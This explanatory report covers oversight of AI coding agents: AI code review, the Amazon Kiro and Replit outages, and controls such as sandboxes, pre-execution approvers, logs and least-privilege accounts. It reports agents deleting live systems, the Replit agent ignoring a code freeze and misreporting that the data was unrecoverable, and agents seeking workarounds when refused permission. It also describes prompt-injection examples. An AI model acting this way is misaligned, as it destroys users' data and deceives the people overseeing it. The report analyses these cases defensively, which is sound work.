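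By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or things that the change had broken, and the team had fixed them all. In one case, a line in the old program both checked a value and added a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust omits that kind of check from the version users receive, so the file was never added there. The fault did not appear in the version developers use for testing, and someone comparing the two lines could easily have missed it too.

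This is Sumner's own account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. Willison (2026) independently confirmed one part of it when he found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. His finding shows that the new version is in wide use, but not how good it is.

The job also suited this method unusually well. The old program already defined the correct behaviour in almost every case, and years of tests recorded it. For the payment fix, the old behaviour is wrong, so somebody has to decide what should replace it. Sumner's team could also keep maintaining Bun because the Rust code closely follows the Zig code they already knew. When an agent writes a large program from scratch, the company's engineers have no such knowledge of the code.

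### Control without reading the code

Sumner could have read any line of code that worried him, but the operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built her system alone. She used coding agents to create a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and note-taking support, and other agents reviewed the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

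She kept control of a few decisions and delegated nearly everything else. She described each feature and approved the plan before an agent started work. Afterwards she tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system, and nothing went into production without her approval. The agents could not reach production data. She also decided which lessons from past mistakes went into the rulebook that the main agent read at the start of each session.

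This worked fairly well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. She could not tell by looking whether a backup was usable, so she depended on automated monitors. Several of them confirmed only that a backup step had taken place, not that a working backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report left missing checks out of its pass rate, counting only those that had returned a result. In the most serious case, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as broken and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

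The operator learned to test her checks by deliberately recreating a fault and seeing whether the right check failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four sets of published security guidance that she had not used to create them. The checks already covered 69 of 84 items, which is respectable for someone without training, but this only means that a check existed for each of those 69.

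In this case, an untrained person kept control of the important decisions while her monitors misled her in four different ways. A single case can show that both are possible, but not how often either happens. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that her method reduced defects or that the platform was secure. They also note that she helped create the system and the rules for governing it, so she had reason to judge them favorably.

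### Approving code without understanding it

Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment relevant to what a reviewer can know. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, showed them each change and summarised what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers did not tell the students that they would be asked questions afterwards.

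Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on twelve questions about their own code, such as what a given piece was for or how changing it would affect the page. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent group started with better code but did only slightly better. Among students whose first versions had been equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

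The way students reviewed the agent's work seemed to matter. Those who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a test of background knowledge, so their way of reviewing may not explain the whole difference. Their average was still below that of the group that wrote its own code.

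The experiment used students, a toy project and GPT-4.1, a now well outdated model. A newer agent might write clearer code or explain it better, but a better agent also gives its user less reason to check the code. The students reviewed changes they had requested themselves, whereas a colleague who first sees the payment fix in a pull request has even less context. If reading code teaches less than writing it, as the results suggest, a team that stops writing code will gradually get worse at reviewing it. Bainbridge predicted much the same for the operators of automated plants.

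### AI reviewers

The obvious response to the shortage of human readers is to have a model review the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer examines every pull request at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer less talkative than it could have been. Programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so a comment has to be worth their time. Trębacz and colleagues express this as a sum:

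*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a model reviewing a shop's code is 30% sure it has found a double charge, which would create 100 hours of work if it were real. Checking takes one hour, and a false alarm does harm equal to another two hours through lost trust. The expected benefit of commenting is 30 − 1 − 1.4, or 27.6 hours, so the comment is worth making. For a bug that would create only three hours of work, the result is −1.5 hours, so the model should not comment. A review with no comments therefore means only that the model found nothing it considered worth raising, and it may still have suspected a bug. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

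AI reviewers have since improved quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. In February 2026, the best model found 47.7% of the bugs within its first five comments. By July, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Results were up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from a large company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

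The same paper reports that human reviewers alone caught only 50% of the bugs, but this figure can't be used to compare them with the models. The researchers chose about half of the bugs from those that human reviewers had caught before the merge and half from those they had missed, so the human score was bound to be 50%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, so it would have helped them. People were better than the models at noticing maintainability problems but worse at noticing severe bugs. The test counts only known bugs, so it does not measure how many of the models' other comments were wrong.

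### Whether a model can check its own work

OpenAI's reviewer and the agent whose code it reviews are the same underlying model, given different tasks. If that model hasn't learned that reloading the page gets around a disabled button, it may write the faulty fix and then approve it.

There is some evidence of this problem. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's own code, and it consistently found fewer of them in code written by Codex than in code written by people. Its results on Codex's code also worsened faster as it had less time to think. In everyday use, authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Codex's remaining bugs may simply be harder to find, and people may respond differently to comments on code they did not write, so these results don't prove that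 the reviewer shares the author's blind spots. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. The differences are modest, but they fit the objection better than they fit OpenAI's view.

Reviewing code in a fresh session does help. In the Bun project, copies of Claude caught serious memory errors another copy had just written. The reviewers had the same training as the author, but they had different instructions and none of its reasons for believing the code was right. Sumner compares this to the usual practice of having someone other than the author review a change, since authors want their own work accepted. But separate instructions can't give the model knowledge it lacks. The 19 regressions got past the author, at least two reviewers and the whole test suite.

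Access to the rest of the code also helps. OpenAI found that a reviewer that could search the repository and run programs caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff. A company can give the reviewer this access and still withhold the author's reasoning, as in Sumner's method. But models don't always make much use of it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps, and some models were misled by descriptions of what a change did.

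Tests are the most independent check because they depend on running the code, not on how it looks. They are much less useful if the same agent writes the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks the task is to disable the button will write a test that presses the button twice, and the test will pass. Bun's tests were so valuable because they existed before the translation and Claude was not allowed to change them.

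Adding more AI reviewers seems to help less than one might expect. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, using several agents improved results by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more thoroughly improved them by 5.8% at 10% more cost. But people probably wrote most of the code changes in these experiments, since the changes date back as far as 2015. The experiments therefore don't show whether a second company's model would catch what the author's own model misses.

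### What still needs a person

Much of the search for bugs can already be automated. A model can read every line of every change, which the reviewers at He and colleagues' company could not, and it does not get bored. For a change that is easy to undo and well covered by older tests, such as a new colour for the "Pay" button, an AI review may well be enough. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which kinds of change can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

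The payment fix does not belong in that group. Somebody has to decide whether two identical payments within a minute are a mistake or a customer buying two gift cards, and checking the code against the request can't settle that if the request never mentioned it. Somebody also has to know that the shop's refund system, which isn't in the diff, reads the same payment records. A model with access to all the code might find that link, but a person needs to know enough about the system to tell whether the model looked, and whether the tests it relied on could have failed.

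Amazon reportedly began requiring senior engineers to sign off on some AI-assisted changes, and the Linux kernel project requires a human to certify each contribution. These rules formally restore the shared decision, but they don't give the person who signs more time or knowledge. A company that wants its reviewers to understand its payment system will probably have to let them write some of it, even when an agent would be faster.

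## Amazon's outages and the reported rule on senior sign-off

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such rule. The report followed several outages, first in Amazon's cloud business and then in its online shop. Amazon and unnamed members of its staff disagree about how much AI tools contributed.

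### Thirteen hours in December

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, rents out computing power and storage. In mid-December 2025, one of its services, Cost Explorer, stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Customers use Cost Explorer to see their AWS spending, so its failure did not take down their websites.

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. Engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. An environment is a running copy of a service and everything it needs. Deleting and rebuilding a programmer's private copy is often a sensible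 way to fix a fault, but doing the same to the live copy leaves customers without the service until the new one works.

On 20 February Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. No customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It has since required a second person to review access to production.

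The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said it was entirely false that this outage had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told the news site GeekWire that there had been an incident, but in another part of the company (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

### An agent with a person's access

The Financial Times's and Amazon's accounts of the December outage overlap more than the dispute over them suggests. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Amazon agrees that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and its new review requirement addresses the missing approval.

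Suppose the shop's administrator gave a developer permission to delete the live payment database during an emergency, and forgot to revoke it. The mistake does no harm for two years, because the developer has no reason to delete the database and may not even know that she can. Then she asks an agent to clear up some corrupted records. The agent works under her account, finds that it can delete the database, and does so to build a clean one.

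Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person would probably be much less likely to do it. People usually hesitate or ask a colleague before deleting a live service, if only because they might lose their jobs. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, observed in June 2026 that agents have no such fears. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him on what he calls "goal-seeking behavior", in which an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it. If the agent is told that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. This sounds a lot like what Kiro reportedly did.

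The outage therefore would not have happened without both the loose permissions and the agent's decision, and "user error" covers only the permissions. Amazon has a reason to prefer that explanation because it sells Kiro to customers.

It is also unclear what the engineer approved. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, so someone had either changed that setting or approved the action. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that the setting had been changed. The employee also called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

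According to Brandwine, every agent at Amazon now has its own identity. The activity log records that an agent acted on a person's behalf, rather than attributing the action to that person, and whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes. This makes it easier to find out afterwards what happened. It would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage unless the agent also had narrower permissions than the engineer.

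### The shopping site in March

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for almost six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

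On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, held a meeting about the outages. Amazon and the press give quite different accounts of the meeting and what led to it. The newspaper's account in the table comes from Roytburg, Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) and Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon's account comes mainly from its second statement, published on 11 March.

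| Question | The Financial Times, from internal documents and staff | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | A briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025 | Only one of the incidents reviewed involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| What went wrong? | Engineers used generative AI in new ways for which safeguards were not yet fully established | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread too far |
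| Was the meeting unusual? | It was normally optional, but this time everyone had to attend | It was a routine weekly review |
| Is there a new approval rule? | Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

The two accounts in the first row conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement covers a few outages in a single week, while the briefing described several months. The two sides also count different things, since an engineer who takes an agent's advice and types the change herself has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code.

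Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. But the newspaper saw two versions of the briefing and reported that someone had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Amazon may also have changed its wording. Roytburg quoted the company as saying that "an agent" had drawn the bad advice from the wiki, but its statement now reads "an AI tool".

A Business Insider report, as relayed by NDTV, may explain part of the dispute over the rule. It says Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Two people must review an engineer's work on these systems before it goes ahead. The engineer must also use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and an automated system checks the change against Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

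As described, these requirements depend on which system a change affects and apply whether or not the engineer used AI. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny a new rule for engineers who use AI tools while asking for more approvals on its most important systems. The Financial Times may have described an earlier plan, or one part of a larger one. But Amazon clearly denied the specific rule on senior sign-off, and no published document shows which account is correct.

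Business Insider's figures also give less reason to focus on AI. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its Q tool was one of the causes. In the week's worst outage, on 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than fifty times as many. According to the internal documents, that outage happened because someone released a change without going through Amazon's existing process for formal documentation and approval.

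### Senior sign-off as a design

Other companies may well copy the reported rule, whether or not Amazon adopted it. *Governing AI Agents*, a guide from the Wharton business school, treats the rule as fact and recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customer experience.

There is a good case for requiring senior sign-off, because a senior engineer often knows things that neither an agent nor a junior colleague does. She might know, for instance, that the wiki page describing the shop's payment records is two years out of date. Her review also spreads knowledge and shares the decision, as code review normally does.

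But the rule selects changes by who made them and with what tools, which are poor guides to the harm the changes could do. A junior developer would need a signature to change the colour of the "Pay" button with an agent's help, while a senior engineer could use the same agent to rewrite the payment records without a signature. In a company where agents write most of the code, "AI-assisted" also covers nearly everything, and a developer in a hurry has a reason not to mention the agent. The 90-day reset avoids both problems by selecting the systems that matter most.

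The rule also would not have prevented some of the problems it was supposedly meant to address. Kiro acted on a running service, so requiring sign-off on code changes would have helped only if the rule also covered direct actions in production. If a release system accepts changes that skipped the existing approval process, as reportedly happened on 5 March, it will presumably also accept changes that skipped senior sign-off.

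### A queue of a hundred changes

Even a well-aimed rule needs enough people to carry it out. Suppose a company has ten senior engineers who can each review six changes a day, or 60 in total. Their colleagues submit 50 a day, so the seniors keep up. Then the company adopts coding agents, and submissions rise to 100 a day. The backlog grows by 40 changes a day. After ten working days, 400 changes are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait almost seven more working days for review.

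The company can find more reviewers, but it would need 17 seniors instead of ten. It can also shorten the reviews. A senior who spends four hours a day on reviews has 40 minutes for each of six, but only 24 minutes for each of the ten needed to keep up. Or the company can require signatures on fewer changes. If only the 30 riskiest changes a day need one, the same ten seniors can spend 80 minutes on each, twice as long as before the agents arrived.

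A company that makes no choice will probably get shorter reviews. When 400 changes are waiting, developers ask when their work will be ready, managers pass the question on, and the seniors start reading faster. Every change still carries the required signature, but the signature is weaker evidence of a careful review. He and colleagues found signs of this in the growing number of silent approvals at the company they followed. Brandwine says of people who repeatedly approve agents' actions that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

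Urgent repairs add to the problem. The shop can't leave its payment fix in a queue for a week while customers pay twice, so it will need an emergency route around the sign-off. The first few uses will be for emergencies, but if nothing goes wrong, people will start to use the route for changes that are merely late. Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, where people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and it becomes the usual way of working.

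The number of submissions is also partly Amazon's own choice. By the time of the March outages, it had been public knowledge for almost a year and a half that the company expected its developers to use AI for many programming tasks, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. Engineers who no longer gain anything from using AI for its own sake may submit fewer changes for others to read.

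### Fewer people to sign

Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they had to handle a greater number of urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in disruptions, and nothing published so far shows that they caused any of the outages. Incidents could also have become more common because engineers were releasing more changes.

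The cuts matter more directly to whether a sign-off rule could work. In the example above, losing two of the ten seniors reduces review capacity from 60 changes a day to 48. That is too few even for the 50 daily submissions the team had before the agents arrived, and at 100 submissions the backlog would grow by 52 a day. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* makes the same objection in general terms, that the reported rule would give more work to a much smaller workforce. It quotes a long-standing employee who called the daily workload "untenable".

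How far this applies to Amazon depends on who left. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, according to Roytburg, and many of them may have reviewed little code. Losing 30,000 office staff doesn't reduce review capacity by the same proportion. But a company that cuts staff because it expects AI to do more of the work should first count the people who will need to sign off on that work.

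### Replit's deleted database

Replit, a company that lets people build and run software by describing it to an agent, had a similar failure in July 2025 and responded differently. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit and posting about it day by day. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted his production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

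Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent helping him develop the app could also access the live app's data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days, the company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent that deletes everything while building an app destroys only test data.

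A sign-off rule could not have helped Lemkin, who had no senior engineer to ask. Replit had decided what its agent could access, and only Replit could change that for all its customers at once, so Masad treated the deletion as a fault in the product. In Amazon's case, the company both made the tool and employed the person using it, and it blamed how that person's access had been set up.

Replit's remedy also takes up no reviewer time, however many changes the agent makes, but it protects live data only while the agent is building something. The AWS engineers were apparently using Kiro on a service that customers already depended on, so a separate test copy would not have protected it. To protect it, they would have had to give Kiro permission to change the service but not to delete it.

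## Limits, logs and reversal: control without approving every step

An administrator can allow an agent to change a live service but not delete it. That one decision applies to every action the agent takes, without anyone having to watch. A company can combine such limits with logs of what the agent did and ways to undo it. People then make fewer decisions, but each one covers many actions, so a bad one does more damage.

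Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries gave similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026). They told organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong and to monitor their agents continuously. They also suggested dropping some low-value tasks, which may be safer than giving them to an agent. According to TechInformed, the agencies advised against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and recommended starting with low-risk work.

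### How OpenAI limits its own coding agents

In the same month, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) described how the company controls Codex in its own engineering work. It is unusually concrete, printing some of the actual settings. But OpenAI sells Codex, and the paper gives no figures on how often these measures prevented harm or failed to.

The sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do. If Codex misunderstands "clear out the old files", it can delete only files it has permission to change, which under OpenAI's settings are mainly those in the engineer's development folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, adds that the folders there containing the project's Codex settings and version history are read-only by default. An agent inside the sandbox therefore can't loosen the settings or erase earlier versions of the code.

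Network rules are meant to stop an agent from sending passwords or customer data to outsiders and from reading instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). In OWASP's example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent follows instructions hidden in the bug report. OpenAI lets Codex contact expected sites freely, blocks some, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return stored copies of pages from OpenAI's index instead of live pages. This reduces the risk of prompt injection, but OpenAI still warns users not to trust the results.

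Limits are of little use if a busy engineer can switch them off, so OpenAI manages the settings centrally. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't. For its own engineers, OpenAI requires Codex to stay in the sandbox. They must also log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which keeps their use of Codex under its controls and in its records.

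Some useful commands have to run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI sets rules for them according to risk. Codex may list pull requests or inspect the state of running servers without approval, while certain dangerous commands need approval or are forbidden. Auto-review, the automated approver, handles many of the other requests. An engineer who sees only a few prompts a day is more likely to read them.

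Logs help people investigate after something goes wrong. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not whether anybody asked for it. Codex can also record the engineer's request, each approval or refusal, the results of commands, and the connections that the network rules allowed or blocked. A log like this could have settled whether an Amazon engineer approved the deletion that took down Cost Explorer.

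When security software flags something odd on an engineer's computer, an AI system at OpenAI reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team. This is probably the only practical way to handle so many records. But the team's first view of an incident is then a model's summary, so the team should sometimes check the original logs too.

Logging can also compromise privacy, because requests can contain source code and personal data. Codex exports no logs of this kind by default, and when a company turns them on, the text of requests stays hidden unless the company changes another setting. OpenAI records that text for its own staff. A small firm that keeps the defaults may have much less information for investigating an accident.

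### An account of the agent's own

An agent that works under its user's account has all of the user's access, which was part of the trouble at Amazon. OWASP (2025) lists identity and privilege abuse among ten major risks for AI agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains that borrowed credentials also make it unclear who did what, and that attackers can exploit this to gain more access. It describes OWASP's remedy as "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

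In practice, each agent gets its own account, as agents at Amazon now do. Auth0, which sells identity software, recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the tools the agent needs at that step. For the shop's payment fix, the agent might get two hours of access to a test database. An expiry time would also have ended the emergency permission the shop's administrator forgot to revoke. The cloud version of Codex removes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts work.

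With separate accounts, the shop can stop an agent from approving its own change. It can let the agent's account open pull requests but not merge them, and this restriction holds whatever the agent has read or been told. OWASP also advises companies not to accept another model's approval in place of human review. He and colleagues are less strict and would exempt some kinds of change.

Someone also has to be able to cancel the agent's access quickly. Auth0 recommends a way to do this without locking out the developer, who can then keep working on the problem. The shop should name this person and a deputy, and both should have tried cancelling access at least once. Cancelling access stops further actions but does not undo earlier ones, and an agent stopped halfway through moving payment records may leave them worse off than if it had finished.

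### Seeing what a command does before accepting it

Rules about commands have a basic weakness. The same command can do different things in different places, so an approver that sees only the command can't tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a standard instruction to remove old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another, where somebody has changed the script behind it, it deletes the source code and its history.

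The paper's system, Caper, runs the command first and decides afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sealed environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. A separate model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and a short report of its effects. It then allows or blocks the command.
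4. If the model allows it, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, the user asked for a routine database update, but the script also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the script that did the update.

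The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 programming tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly causes harm, such as leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Each of these has a harmless version with the same request and command, so the researchers can measure how often an approver blocks safe work.

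| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | not applicable |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode was the best of the six existing systems on SABER, and YoloFS was the best on the other set. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. In 36 of the 102 dangerous runs the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. An independent approver seems to matter as much as the summary.

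The most important result may be the 1.0%, a single task out of 102. Without the effects report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins and still let more harm through than Caper did. Approvers usually have to trade missed dangers against needless interruptions, but better evidence reduced both. The agent and approver together cost about two cents per task.

The comparison with auto mode is somewhat generous to Caper. In the fairest SABER test, which runs Caper inside Claude Code, Caper's miss rate is 10.0% and auto mode's is 14.8%. The researchers also replaced Anthropic's classifier model with the OpenAI model that Caper uses, so the auto mode figures are not miss rates for the version Anthropic sells. They ran each task once and revised SABER's scoring to remove false alarms, though Caper also did better under the original scoring, at 9.0% against 16.0%. YoloFS-Ext is their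 own extension of an earlier test, and the harm in it is hidden exactly where Caper looks.

Caper can restore only what is inside the sealed environment. It can't recall a message, a card payment or a password that has already gone out, so it keeps the network off and only records attempts to send anything. This means a command that needs an answer from the payment provider can't be fully tested, although a stand-in could supply a fake answer. A malicious program might also detect the test environment and hold back its harmful actions until later, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapts in this way.

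### Releasing a change slowly and taking it back

A snapshot protects the agent's workspace, but not the customers who use the payment fix after its release. Releasing the fix gradually catches common faults early but is almost useless for rare ones. Suppose the shop takes 20,000 payments a day and first sends 1% of them through the new code. If the fix double-charges one customer in twenty, it affects ten people on the first day instead of a thousand, and the shop can then stop the release. With 1% of payments going through the new code, a fault that affects one payment in ten thousand would appear only about once in fifty days.

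The shop also needs a way to reverse the agent's changes. OpenAI advises Codex users to save versions of their code often, so that they can undo an agent's work in small steps. Reverting a payment system's code is easier than reversing its effects. The old version may be unable to read records that the new one has written, restoring last night's backup loses this morning's payments, and neither step refunds customers.

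The shop should therefore practise the whole procedure on a copy, including restoring a backup, and time it. The case Ferris and Bonilla described showed that monitors alone can't prove that a backup works.

### An agent that learns when to ask

Fixed limits don't indicate when a user wants an agent to check in. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve about losing their understanding of the code.

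Hedwig is an experimental coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. Hard limits, such as never writing to the production settings, apply regardless of the model's output. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect and how often the developer has refused similar actions.

In the researchers' demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig marked them for later review. It stopped to ask for approval only when the score was below 0.20. Hedwig asks less often in a part of the code after several approvals there, and more often after refusals. The developer can inspect these preferences and withdraw trust for one area without resetting the rest.

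The researchers tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes, using invented decision histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. A separate model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's wishes in its instruction file, asked about two and skipped two that the instructions explicitly required it to raise. For the permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code not at all.

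This was a single run without real users, and Hedwig started with a training history that Claude Code lacked. The run shows that the mechanism works but provides little evidence that developers are safer with it.

Learning from approvals is also risky. In the test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. People who click through prompts without reading them easily reach that rate, so an agent that learned from them would learn that it could stop asking. Hedwig also takes account of how carefully a developer reviews changes, which may help. Nothing the agent learns should be able to change an administrator's hard limits.

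### Eight actions at the shop

The shop has a public website and a payments database, and its administrator wants agents to work on both. For each action, she can ask whether the shop could undo it and how many people it would affect. The rules below are one reasonable set for such a shop.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Rule | Owner | Way to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit checkout code in a private copy | Yes, through version control | One developer | No approval inside the sandbox | The developer | Interrupt the run and discard the copy |
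| Install an outside software package | Partly, since its code may already have run | The agent's sandbox | Only packages on an approved list | Security administrator | Remove the package from the list and rebuild the sandbox |
| Change wording on the public website | Yes, within minutes | Every visitor | Tests and an AI review, then gradual release | Website lead | Restore the previous page |
| Release the payment fix | The code yes, the charges only by refund | Every paying customer | Review by a payments engineer, then 1% of payments | Payments lead | Send all payments through the old code |
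| Read customers' payment records | No, if the data leaks | Every past customer | Test data only; no access to live records | Database administrator | Cancel the agent's credentials |
| Change the structure of the payments database | Only with a tested backup, and perhaps with losses | All payments | Rehearsal on a copy, then approval by two people | Database administrator | Pause at a planned checkpoint and restore |
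| Send refund emails | No | Every recipient | The agent drafts; a person sends a small batch first | Head of customer service | Hold the outgoing mail |
| Change the agents' own limits | Yes, but not what agents do in the meantime | Every agent in the company | No agent may do it; two people must agree | Head of security | Restore the last approved settings |

The number of people an action affects would be a poor guide, on its own, to whether it needs approval. Every visitor sees the website's wording, but the shop can correct it so quickly that a person need not approve each change. Reading payment records is risky even though it changes nothing, because a leak can't be undone.

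Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a customer complaint, telling the agent to send the payment records to an outside address. The agent reads the complaint while working on the double charges and tries to follow the instruction. But it has no credentials for the live records, and the network rules block the address. The log records the attempt, the database administrator cancels the agent's account, and the developer keeps working under her own account.

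A cleverer attacker would ask the agent to add a line to the checkout code that later sends him card details. The agent is allowed to edit that code, so none of those limits applies, and the attack depends on whether the payments engineer notices the line. She does at least have fewer changes to read because of the rules.

### Who writes the settings

One objection is that these controls only move authority. An engineer who can't override a limit has lost some of it to whoever wrote the limit. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for coding systems. At the highest level, people approve only the policies that govern the agent and any exceptions to them, so whoever writes those policies holds most of the remaining control.

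In OpenAI's Codex, new central requirements apply to every matching user as soon as an administrator saves them, so one person could loosen the limits on hundreds of agents in a minute. She could also loosen limits by accident, because OpenAI applies only the first group rule that matches a user. If an engineer belongs to two groups, a limit that appears only in the second matching rule has no effect on him.

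People can review agents' settings much more easily than everything agents do. OpenAI's published example settings are a few lines each. A company with a hundred code changes a day might change its agents' limits once a month, and two people can read that change properly. OWASP recommends treating the files that steer agents as critical to security and requiring explicit approval for every edit. OpenAI advises companies to put such settings under change control and to check periodically whether individual computers still follow them.

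A company can also require two people to loosen the limits, one to propose the change and another to approve it, while letting anyone on call tighten them or stop an agent alone. Loosening needs the second person because a mistake could lose the shop its payments database, whereas stopping an agent by mistake only sets work back a few hours. Codex supports part of this arrangement through centrally enforced command rules, which can forbid a command or require approval for it but can't grant permission. When rules conflict, the strictest one applies.

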